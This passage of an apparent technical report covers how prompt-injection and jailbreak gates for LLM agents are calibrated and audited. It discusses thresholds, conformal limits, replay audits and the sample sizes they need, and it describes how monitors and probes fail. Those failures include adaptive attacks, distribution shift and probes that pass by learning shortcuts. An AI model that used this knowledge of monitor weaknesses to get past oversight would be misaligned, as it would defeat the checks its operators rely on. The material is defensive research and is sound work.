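The blocking threshold depends only on how many times worse a breach is than a needless refusal. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If a breach is ten times as bad (*L* = 10*B*), the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

The rule does not count any loss from refusing a breach. That is reasonable when the injection replaces the user's answer, but some models do the user's task and follow the injection in the same response. Refusing then withholds a useful answer, so *L* should be the damage from the breach minus the value of that answer.

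One product may need several thresholds. An injected email could spoil a summary, which someone can redo in a minute, or it could trigger a payment. The operator might set the threshold at 9.1% for the summary and 0.1% for the payment.

### Thresholds too low to estimate

To use a threshold of 0.1%, an operator has to know that attacks scored below it succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. If none of *n* similar attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on their success rate is about 3/*n*. The operator would therefore need to observe about 3,000 low-scoring attacks with no successes.

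Qin and colleagues had 500 test attacks for each prompt template. With template 4, all 500 failed against Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, which shows only that the success rate is probably below 0.6%. That bound would justify letting such attacks through if a breach were up to about 166 times as bad as a refusal. If a breach is 1,000 times as bad, the data can't justify letting any detected attack through, so the harm-triggered gate makes the same decisions as an attack-triggered one.

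The rule can be stricter than blocking on detection. Suppose a document has a 1% chance of containing an injection, and such injections succeed 20% of the time. The breach probability is 0.2%, so a gate with a threshold of 0.1% would refuse the document even though it has a 99% chance of being clean. An operator would usually do better to reduce the damage *L*, for example by requiring approval for payments. If approval cut *L* from 1,000*B* to 10*B*, the threshold would rise to 9.1% and the agent could read the document.

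### The trade-off in the BASIS results

The counts from BASIS can be used to estimate how large *L* can be before letting attacks through stops being worthwhile. On sentiment classification, BASIS's presence probe refused every attack, so it serves as the baseline. With template 1, the model resisted 235 of 500 attacks. BASIS let 214 of those through, which recovered 214 tasks, but it also let through 19 breaches. This is better than refusing every attack if 214*B* is greater than 19*L*, which means that a breach must be less than about 11 times as bad as a refusal.

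The table repeats this calculation for other tests. The first four rows and the last use Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification. Each test had 500 attacks except the last, which had 50.

| Test | Tasks recovered | Extra breaches | Highest worthwhile *L* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Template 0 | 282 | 8 | 35*B* |
| Template 1 | 214 | 19 | 11*B* |
| Template 2 | 415 | 9 | 46*B* |
| Template 3 | 422 | 6 | 70*B* |
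| Translation, Qwen3-32B, strongest template | 191 | 50 | 3.8*B* |
| Template 3, strongest optimised attack | 3 | 12 | 0.25*B* |

A wrong sentiment label may well do less harm than 11 refusals, but a leaked customer record won't. Under the strongest optimised attack, the trade is worthwhile only if a breach does less than a quarter of the harm of a refusal, which would be true of very few products. That row may make the trade look slightly worse than it is, because the presence probe alone might also have missed some of the 12 breaches. All the rows may overstate the number of tasks recovered, since a model can resist an injection and still fail the task.

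A small share of optimised attacks can greatly lower the highest worthwhile *L*. If 10% of the attacks on template 3 were optimised, it would fall from 70*B* to about 22*B*. If half were, it would fall below 4*B*.

These figures apply to the thresholds Qin and colleagues used. For an operator with *L* = 20*B*, BASIS with template 1 would be worse than refusing every detected attack, but a lower breach threshold might be better than both. The rule gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%. Using it makes sense only if about 4.8% of the attacks with a score of 0.048 succeed.

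### Good rankings and wrong probabilities

AUROC can't show whether a probability is accurate, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a bug halved every score, AUROC would stay the same, but an attack with a true breach probability of 12% would score 6% and get through a gate with a threshold of 9.1%.

When Qin and colleagues tested the presence probe on new attack types, the AUROC was 1.000 for every combination of training and test attacks. It couldn't distinguish a better probe from a worse one, so they also measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. An attack scored at 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss and one scored at 0.6 adds 0.51, even if both rank above every clean input. Log loss did vary, and it was lowest when the training data mixed all the attack types.

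A reliability curve directly checks whether predicted probabilities match how often breaches occur. The operator groups held-out attacks by predicted probability and plots each group's observed breach rate against its average prediction. With perfect calibration, the points lie on the diagonal. The numbers below are invented.

| Predicted probability | Attacks | Average prediction | Observed breach rate |
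|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 5% | 600 | 2% | 3% |
| 5% to 20% | 200 | 10% | 22% |
| Above 20% | 200 | 60% | 65% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of attacks in each group. Here it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 4 percentage points, or 0.04. The gap is largest, at 12 points, in the middle group, which contains the 9.1% threshold, so an operator should check the gap near the threshold as well as the average.

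Recalibration replaces each score with one that fits the observed rates better. Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, on labelled cases that the probe did not train on:

new *p* = σ(*a* × log-odds of old *p* + *b*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.2, a score of 5% becomes about 15%. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can correct more complicated errors but needs more data. Neither method can separate breaches from resisted attacks that have the same score.

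### Estimating risk from sampled continuations

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) trained a gate to estimate the probability that a partial answer will end up unsafe. The target model continued each partial answer 16 times, for up to 512 tokens each time, and a judge model labelled each result safe or unsafe. The gate was trained to predict the fraction labelled unsafe, so four unsafe results out of 16 gave a training value of 0.25. StreamGuard's training is similar, but its continuations come from other models.

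ProbGuard reads the 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities at each step, and doesn't need the model's activations. Huang and colleagues trained it on the first 5 to 15 tokens of answers to harmful prompts. The table shows its calibration error after ten tokens on three sets of prompts.

| Target model | PKU | WildGuard | SEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.099 |
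| Gemma 2 9B | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.035 |

ProbGuard's average calibration error is 0.037, compared with 0.131 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best of the 13 other methods overall. ProbGuard had the lowest error in eight of the nine tests, but ShieldHead did slightly better on Llama 3 with SEval, at 0.094. In a separate comparison, ProbGuard's error fell as the partial answer got longer, from 0.023 after five tokens to 0.014 after 20.

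The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained on the same kind of target as the test used, while most of the other methods were trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Recalibrating their scores on a few hundred sampled answers might have removed much of ProbGuard's advantage. The sampled targets seem to matter more than the token probabilities. A version of ProbGuard given only the chosen tokens had a slightly lower calibration error on PKU for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2, though a higher one for Llama 3. That version would suit an operator whose model provider doesn't return token probabilities.

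An error of 0.099 is larger than the 9.1% threshold for *L* = 10*B*, so even this gate would need more calibration before an operator could apply the cost rule to a Llama model. The targets have two further limits at low probabilities, and the first comes from the number of samples. If the true risk is 5%, all 16 continuations will be safe 44% of the time, and a single unsafe one gives an estimate of 6.25%. Huang and colleagues found that 3.6% of decisions changed when they used 128 samples instead of 16. Training on many examples averages out some of this noise.

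The predicted probability is the chance that a particular judge will mark the answer unsafe, and averaging doesn't remove that judge's errors. The judge marked as unsafe 5.8% of the answers that the PKU dataset labels safe, so a partial answer that always ends safely could get a target of about 6%. ECE doesn't measure this error because the test targets come from the same judge. People and models also disagree about what "unsafe" means. GPT-5 marked 41.4% of the same safe answers as unsafe.

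Using only the first ten tokens, ProbGuard also cut jailbreak success against Qwen3-8B from an average of 53.8% to 0.8% on one set of requests and from 37.8% to 0.7% on another. Every request was harmful, so the test doesn't measure how many harmless answers the gate would stop.

### Setting a limit on breaches

An operator who can't put a price on a breach may find it easier to decide what share of attacks may get through. Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold that keeps this share below a limit, α. It takes *n* labelled cases and finds the most permissive threshold for which:

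(breaches let through + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next case is a breach the gate misses.

Suppose an operator has 99 attacks with known outcomes and sets α at 5%. The gate may let four breaches through, because (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. If the five lowest scores among the breaches are 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.22, the gate can pass every attack that scores below 0.22. This guarantees that residual attack success, the share of new attacks that pass the gate and breach the model, is at most 5% on average.

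"On average" here means across the different sets of 99 attacks the operator might have collected. For a single set with four missed breaches, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of missed breaches is about 9%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the operator would have to let fewer breaches through or test more attacks.

The guarantee holds even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. If the scores are poor, the method meets the limit by refusing more inputs. With *n* cases, the smallest limit it can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 0.1% limit needs at least 999 cases with no missed breaches. For 95% confidence, it needs about 3,000, as in the earlier calculation for high-stakes actions.

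The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the new case must be like a random draw from the same pool as the calibration cases. An attacker who studies the gate for weak points breaks this assumption.

### Separate limits within a tool call

A single limit can hide failures in the most dangerous part of an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice. An email may legitimately supply the amount, but it shouldn't change the account that receives the money. The paper therefore divides a tool call into fields and gives each field a role, such as "target" for a recipient or account and "content" for the body of an email.

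Targets made up about 12% of all fields in the tests. A 1% limit on violations across all fields would therefore allow violations in about 8% of targets (1%/0.12) if every violation occurred in a target. On one benchmark, a gate with a 10% overall limit had an overall violation rate of 2.9%, yet it let through every attacked target field.

Rahman and colleagues apply conformal risk control to each role separately. Their score measures how much more closely a field resembles the untrusted text than the user's request. If the score is too high, the gate replaces the value with a trusted one when it can, and otherwise rejects the call or requests help. They tested the method on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

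| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, flagged calls rejected | Tasks completed, trusted values restored | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal limit for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold for each argument, no guarantee | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

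Separate limits stopped every attack but interfered with almost a third of the harmless fields. The score was only moderately good, with an AUROC of 0.71 for targets, so a strict limit required many refusals. An operator with a modest *L* might reasonably prefer the fixed thresholds. Both completion figures are estimates, because the recorded agents couldn't try something else after a block.

Rare roles are also hard to certify. Certifying a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes about 300 fields, but each calibration set had at most 22 credential fields, and there were about 91 across all the models. Rahman and colleagues certified credentials, targets and commands as one group. That certificate doesn't guarantee a 1% limit for credentials alone, which is the problem that separate limits are meant to solve.

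### How much a gate must refuse

A limit can also be impossible to meet without refusing a large share of inputs, however good the scores are. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Let μ be the failure rate with no gate and α the highest acceptable failure rate among the outputs that the gate lets through. Even a perfect gate must refuse at least:

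(μ − α) / (1 − α)

To see why, suppose the gate refuses a share *r* of the inputs and every refused input would have failed. The remaining inputs can fail at a rate of at most α, so μ can't exceed *r* + α(1 − *r*). Solving for *r* gives the formula.

Kotte studied errors in tasks such as extracting names from text, where a 72-billion-parameter model failed 24% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require refusing at least 15.6% of inputs. For a 3-billion-parameter model that failed 42% of the time, the minimum was 35.6%.

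The same formula applies to breaches. With template 1, 53% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded without a defence. To keep breaches below 5% of the attacks that pass, any gate would have to refuse at least 50.5% of all attacks. BASIS refused 53.4%, and 19 (8.2%) of the 233 attacks that passed were breaches. Its residual attack success is lower, at 3.8%, because that measure divides by all 500 attacks. An operator who found these refusals unacceptable would gain more from a stronger template than from a better probe.

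Kotte also found that a threshold calibrated on one dataset missed its 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers to another. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each observed result, missed the target just as often at every setting tested. The new datasets had failure rates between 40% and 84%, so meeting the target would have required very high refusal rates. When the data changed gradually, however, adjusting the threshold cut violations from 15 of 25 cases to one.

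These methods also get feedback only on the outputs they let through. Kotte proves that, if the data can change arbitrarily, no method with this limited feedback can guarantee the target and still let outputs through. When a monitor also received feedback on what the refused outputs would have caused, it had no violations in the 16 transfers. A gate that blocks attacks likewise gets no feedback on the inputs it refuses, unless the operator runs some of them through an isolated copy of the model.

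### Guarantees for conversations

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies conformal methods to jailbreaks that develop over several turns. It scores the conversation at each turn and ends it when the score crosses a threshold. It sets the threshold using malicious conversations in which the first harmful answer is labelled. This guarantees that it will stop at least a chosen share of new malicious conversations before the user sees a harmful answer.

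This version is harm-triggered because its labels mark harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that checks only prompts and uses labels that mark the first malicious prompt. The same kind of guarantee then applies to detecting attacks, regardless of what the model would have answered.

The calibration set can be small, but a small set limits how high the target can usefully be. With *n* conversations and a target of stopping 90%, the threshold must stop at least 0.9 × (*n* + 1) of them in time, which means 55 out of 60, or all 15 out of 15. A 95% target with 15 conversations would require stopping 15.2 of them, which is impossible, so the method meets the target by ending every conversation immediately.

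Zhang and colleagues found no violations in 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, but the trade-off between stopping attacks and ending harmless conversations varied much more. With gates that ended 5% of harmless conversations, between 3.4% and 12.5% of attacks written by an attacking model still succeeded. On two datasets of jailbreaks written by people, 19.8% and 47.2% succeeded. An operator could still guarantee that 95% of the human-written attacks would fail, but would have to end far more than 5% of harmless conversations.

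When the calibration data left out some attack strategies and the test used them, the guarantee still held in most cases but not all.

### Guards that give no score

Some hosted guards return only "block" or "allow", so the operator has no threshold to adjust. If the guard is a general language model that follows a written policy, the operator can change the policy's wording instead. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) generates many versions of the policy and tests each on held-out attacks. It keeps the versions whose missed-attack rate is low enough after allowing for chance, then chooses the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

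The allowance for chance has to grow with the number of versions tested. If an operator tests one version and it misses five of 500 attacks, the 95% upper limit on its missed-attack rate is about 2.1%. If the operator picks from 20 versions, the limit for the same result rises to about 3.0%, because one may look good by luck.

Jawad and colleagues count every attack that the guard allows as a miss, so their method produces an attack-triggered defence. An operator could adapt it by counting an allowed attack as a miss only if the target model follows it. Any later edit to the policy would invalidate the certificate, because small changes in wording can alter a language model's decisions.

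### What breaks calibration

A threshold can stop working even if nobody changes the gate, most obviously when a new kind of attack appears. In Qin and colleagues' strongest adaptive test, raw attack success rose from 10% to 90%, so a score that once meant a small risk could now mean a large one. Rahman and colleagues bound how far a conformal guarantee can fail. If 10% of cases come from a new source and the rest are unchanged, a 2% limit can rise to at most 12%. Operators usually don't know the share of new cases, so this bound is more useful for understanding the danger than for promising safety.

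Recalibrating the threshold on the new attacks restores the guarantee but may make the gate useless. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word in what the agent read. With a fixed threshold, the gate let violations through in 4.8% of all target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating by role cut the average to 0.04%, but the gate then changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields. The old score had almost no value against these attacks, and only a better detector could fix that.

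A presence score also becomes wrong when the attack rate changes. Qin and colleagues used equal numbers of clean inputs and attacks. If a probe trained on that mixture gives an input a 90% chance of being an attack, the odds are 9 to 1. In a product where one input in 1,000 is an attack, the odds fall to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The operator can correct the score without retraining if the attacks and clean inputs are otherwise like those in the training data. BASIS's breach probe doesn't need this correction because its training data contained only attacks, though a change in the mix of attacks would still affect it.

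A low attack rate can also make a gate look safer than it is. Suppose 20% of attacks get past a gate and cause a breach. If attacks make up 1% of inputs, 0.2% of all inputs lead to a breach, but this rises to 4% if attacks make up 20% of inputs. A limit calibrated on all traffic at the lower rate would then fail, even though the gate still stops the same share of attacks. Calibrating on attacks alone avoids this problem.

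Editing the system prompt can change the breach rate immediately. On sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B, moving the task to the system message raised the rate from 36% to 53%, and repeating the task after the text reduced the rate to zero. BASIS's breach probe can track some of these changes because it reads the model's attention, but Qin and colleagues did not test it on a new template.

Ordinary inputs from an unfamiliar subject can cause trouble too. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, compared three signals that decide when to change a model's activations to make it safer. They tested each on maths problems and harmful requests that they had not used to build the signals:

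- CAST uses a threshold at one layer of the model, which its developers' search method chose to separate harmful from harmless prompts. It flagged many of the maths problems.
- Latent Guard, the harmfulness detector from Zhao and colleagues, compares a prompt with typical harmful and harmless examples. It missed many harmful requests.
- ALTSTEER measures how closely the prompt's activations match the model's refusal direction, averaged over all layers. It was more consistent on both kinds of input.

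CAST's false alarms cut Llama 3.1's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 74.6% to 0.4%, and Qwen2.5's from 82.9% to 1.1%. With ALTSTEER, both models stayed within half a percentage point of their original accuracy. An operator who tested CAST only on harmful requests and ordinary chat could have missed the drop in accuracy.

ALTSTEER's signal is stable, but it doesn't predict breaches. It activates when the model is already inclined to refuse, and a successful jailbreak may suppress that inclination. A gate triggered by predicted harm would need to combine the signal with other evidence.

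Kwon and colleagues also changed the threshold for the same signal on two models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that triggered the signal and its accuracy over all requests.

| Threshold | Llama 3.1, harmful requests caught | Llama 3.1, accuracy | Qwen2.5, harmful requests caught | Qwen2.5, accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.1 | 96.7% | 74.4% | 96.7% | 44.1% |
| 0 | 76.5% | 89.5% | 80.6% | 92.0% |
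| 0.1 | 67.4% | 86.1% | 59.3% | 83.9% |
| 0.2 | 56.3% | 81.4% | 1.0% | 61.0% |

A threshold of 0.2 still catches more than half of the harmful requests on Llama 3.1 but almost none on Qwen2.5. Copying a threshold from one model to another, or keeping it after the provider updates the model, is therefore unsafe. Lengthening the conversation had a smaller effect. Adding one harmless exchange before a harmful request reduced the share caught on Llama 3.1 from 93.0% to 89.5%.

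### When and how to recalibrate

A threshold applies to only one combination of model version, system prompt, tools and detector. When any of these changes, the operator should run a fixed set of labelled attacks and ordinary tasks before release. A few hundred attacks are enough to detect a large change. With 500 attacks and a breach rate of 36%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, small enough to detect the rise to 53% that followed the change of template.

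The following rules cover the main causes of failure:

1. Keep separate data for training the probe, setting the threshold and testing the result. Leave some whole families of attack out of the first two sets, so that the test includes attacks that are new to the gate.
2. Calibrate the chance of a breach on attacks alone. Estimate the attack rate separately and update it when traffic changes.
3. Set a threshold for each level of damage. If there are too few cases for a rare action, refuse detected attacks on it or require approval.
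4. Include harmless inputs from every subject and language that the product handles, even those that seem to have nothing to do with security.
5. Use Platt scaling if the order of the scores is still good but the probabilities are wrong. Retrain the probe if its AUROC for telling breaches from resisted attacks has fallen, because recalibration can't restore a lost ranking.
6. Recalibrate when the attacks that pass succeed more often than predicted. If the gate passes 200 attacks with an average predicted risk of 2%, the operator should expect about four breaches. Ten or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

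Collecting and labelling new attacks takes time. Until the new threshold is ready, the operator can block any action that could do serious damage whenever an attack is detected, and keep the old threshold for all other actions.

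## How can the defence be audited once deployed?

When a gate blocks an input, the operator can't see what the assistant would have done with it. For example, if the gate blocks a hostile email that a user wanted summarised, the log looks the same whether the assistant would have followed the email's instructions or ignored them. The operator can therefore count the breaches that happened, but not the breaches the gate prevented or the refusals that were unnecessary.

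Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, who learns whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan. The problem also affects comparisons between an old gate and a new one. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that is being improved. If a new gate would pass an input that the old one refused, the log contains no outcome for it.

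An operator can run a refused input through a copy of the model to see what would have happened, whereas a bank can't find out what a rejected applicant would have done.

### Replaying refused inputs

To replay a refused input, the operator makes a copy of the system with the model version, system prompt, conversation and tool results from the moment of the refusal, turns the gate off and lets the copy continue. The copy must have no access to real accounts or outside networks, because some of the attacks will succeed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a similar setup that checks an agent's proposed actions in advance by running each one in a separate copy of the current state and checking the result against safety rules. An auditor can run the same check after a refusal.

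An audit needs more than one run per input, as do the labels for training a breach probe. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), a study of when agents decide to follow injections, includes states from which only some runs end in a breach. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, five replays will all miss the breach 33% of the time, and ten will all miss it 11% of the time.

Each replay needs two labels, one for whether the attack succeeded and one for whether the model completed the user's task. *ExpGuard* (2026), a defence against corrupted agent memories, labels its replays this way and leaves a label blank when the outcome is unclear. The second label matters because refusing an attack the model would have resisted does the user little harm if the model would have failed the task anyway.

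The operator can replay a random sample and scale up the results. In this invented month, the detector recognised 5,000 attacks.

| Gate's decision | Attacks | Sample checked | Breaches in sample | Estimated breaches | Estimated resisted attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refused | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 600 | 400 |
| Passed | 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 40 | 3,960 |

Breach recall is 600/640, or 94%, and FPR-S is 400/4,360, or 9%. Without the replays, the operator would know only that about 1% of the passed attacks were breaches. Even with them, recall is uncertain because the estimate depends on four observed breaches. The 95% confidence interval for missed breaches runs from about 11 to 102, which puts recall between about 85% and 98%.

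These figures leave out attacks that the detector failed to recognise. A random sample of unflagged traffic will contain few of them. If one unflagged input in 10,000 contains an attack, a sample of 2,000 has an 18% chance of including any. Planting test attacks in a copy of the system is a more efficient way to measure what the detector misses.

OpenAI tests new models before release by replaying recent conversations. Its method, Deployment Simulation, removes the old model's response and has the new model write another. The company then estimates how often each kind of bad behaviour will occur and checks the forecast against real traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a test with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they saw any usage data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release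 by Simulating Deployment* reports that, among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

This kind of replay can't measure very rare events. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) puts the limit at one in 200,000 messages. If one message in 10,000 contains an injection and 3% of injections succeed, there will be one breach in about 333,000 messages, which is below that limit. An operator auditing a gate should therefore sample recognised attacks separately from ordinary traffic.

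### Limits of replay

When an operator replays an agent's run, the agent's tools may return different results. The web page that carried the attack may be gone, or the user's inbox may contain new messages. Saved tool results solve this only until the agent does something it didn't do the first time, such as opening a different file. The operator then needs a working copy of the tool or a simulated result. A simulated result may differ from a real one in length, language or structure.

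Forcing the replay to follow the original actions avoids this problem but hides later effects. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, replayed a web agent's tasks and gave it the correct history at every step, whatever it had just done. They had planned to measure whether an injection changed the agent's next action, but their method hid any such change. An audit replay should let the agent continue from its own actions until the task ends.

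Replay also creates a privacy problem, because refused inputs can contain private emails, customer records or source code. The operator can run the replays soon after the refusals, keep the scores and labels, and delete the text. It can also use data only from people who have agreed to its use, as Anthropic did when it reviewed Claude Code sessions. Those people may do different work from other users, so the results may not apply to everyone.

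Labelling errors are harder to notice. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) acknowledges two in its tests. Exact text matching could miss an attack when the agent put the attacker's text inside a longer tool argument. Another rule counted an attack as successful whenever that text appeared in the run and the agent called any action tool. An agent that warned the user about the attacker's address and then sent a normal email could therefore count as breached.

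A language model can judge more complicated outcomes, but its errors depend heavily on its instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gave one model four different prompts for detecting indirect injections. The share it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and false alarms rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. This judge looked for attacks rather than breaches, but a breach judge could be just as sensitive to wording.

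The remedy is to measure the judge's errors and correct for them. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compared six jailbreak judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 cases. Suppose a similar check shows that a judge recognises 90% of breaches and wrongly marks 3% of resisted attacks as breaches. If the judge marks 5% of the passed attacks as breaches, the true rate is:

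(0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 2.3%

More than half of the reported breaches would be errors. The experts' sample should include extra suspected breaches, because a random sample of 100 attacks on a model that resists 97% of them would contain only about three successful attacks.

Planted attacks can avoid the need for a judge. Hermon and colleagues injected questions, such as the one about Stanford University, whose fixed answers were unlikely to appear in the normal output. If the user's task is to count the universities in the document, the mention of Stanford raises the correct count by one. A program can then tell whether the model answered the injected question, counted the university as part of the document or ignored the text.

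### What to record and report

The log of recognised attacks already holds each attack's source, both scores and what the model did next. For an audit, the operator should also save:

- both thresholds and the decision;
- the versions of the model, system prompt, tools, detector and probes;
- the permissions the agent had;
- whether the case belongs to a random sample;
- the number of replays, the result of each one, and who or what labelled it.

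Auditors need both scores to distinguish between different faults. If a missed breach had a high presence score and a low breach score, the defence detected the attack but let it through. If the presence score was low, a defence that blocks every detected attack would have missed it too.

The log must also contain enough information to replay a decision. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes a score for whether an agent's record meets this requirement. Calculating the score doesn't require running a replay, and missing evidence counts as a finding in itself. An operator could apply the same check to a few refusals each month, to find missing information before an incident makes it necessary.

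An audit report should keep the three classes of input separate, since a single accuracy figure mostly reflects whichever class is largest.

| Figure | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Clean inputs refused | Human review of a sample of refusals, and an estimate of all clean traffic |
| Resisted attacks refused (FPR-S) | Replays of refused attacks and outcomes of passed ones |
| Breaches refused (breach recall) | The same replays and outcomes |
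| Passed attacks that became breaches | A random sample of recognised attacks that the gate passed |
| Attacks the detector missed | Planted attacks, plus a sample of unflagged traffic |

The sample of passed attacks has to be random. Breaches that users report are useful for finding faults, but users won't notice every false summary or leaked file, so counting only those breaches would underestimate the rate. Auditors should also report how many outcomes were unclear. If 120 of 200 replays end in a breach and 20 are unclear, the true share could be from 60% to 70%, even before allowing for chance.

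### How many cases an audit needs

The 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* after *n* attacks without a success assumes that the trials are independent. It is the success rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no successes is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The table shows roughly how many attacks an operator must test to be 95% confident that the success rate is below a given limit.

| Successes seen | Below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
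|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,300 |

The operator should choose the number of tests in advance, because testing until the result looks good gives a limit that is too low.

Measuring breach recall takes much more data, because only breaches count towards it. Estimating a recall of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 138 breaches. If 3% of attacks breach the model, the operator has to run about 4,600 attacks to find that many. A test on a weaker prompt or with stronger attacks would produce breaches faster, but its result might not apply to the deployed system.

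Repeated runs of the same attack provide less evidence than new attacks. In the Trajectory Labs test of auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded, but Anthropic reports that they came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%.

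The truth is probably somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, the effective number of trials is:

720 / (1 + 9ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the test would be equivalent to about 131 independent trials, which gives an upper limit of 2.3%. A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ. The 5.83% success rate against OpenAI's Codex doesn't determine ρ either, because those 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. Treating each scenario as one trial is safer. The 4% figure is then an upper limit on the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would succeed within ten attempts.

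Both limits apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack outside that set, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in August 2026. It worked about 80% of the time.

### How a probe can pass a test for the wrong reason

A large test can still mislead if the attacks differ from the clean inputs in some irrelevant way. Fomin trained probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones, so a probe could get many answers right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset was 96.6% accurate.

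Fomin then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in an ordinary test to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The effect on individual datasets was larger. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of new emails from Enron, which are ordinary business messages, when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. An operator adding email to an existing product should expect a rate closer to 17.4%. Fomin tried seven ways to close the gap, and the best improved the result by only 0.7 points.

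Li, Fan and Zhuang found a simpler shortcut in a web agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model, where their probe had mostly learned to recognise a banner full of text. The probe distinguished pages with a malicious banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998, and the score was the same when they replaced the banner's message with scrambled characters. When they compared malicious banners directly with scrambled ones, the AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing.

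For injections hidden in a page's text or a tool result, the probe's AUROCs were 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier scored 1.000 on both using only four numbers: the step in the task, the total number of steps, the prompt's length and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The last number reveals the injection, because adding one always makes the prompt longer. This classifier wouldn't work in a live system, which has no clean version to compare with, but its scores show that the test was too easy, because a detector could pass it without understanding the text.

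Li, Fan and Zhuang had only 20 test tasks for each kind of attack. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found the same problem on a larger scale, with six open models and about 23,000 agent runs per model. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model. Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe followed Dong and colleagues' method, so some of the high scores for Dong and colleagues' exposure probe probably come from position and length too.

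Kale and Vishwanath addressed this by adding two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike has the attack's formatting but a harmless message. The table gives the median across the six models.

| Measure | Familiar applications, standard probe | Familiar applications, matched training | New applications, standard probe | New applications, matched training |
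|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Attacks without special formatting flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Successful attacks flagged | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

Matched training greatly reduced false alarms, but in new applications the probe also missed far more of the attacks without special formatting. The last row uses a stricter threshold than the other rows with percentages, and most of its improvement in familiar applications came from using a different classifier, which already caught 91% without the new examples.

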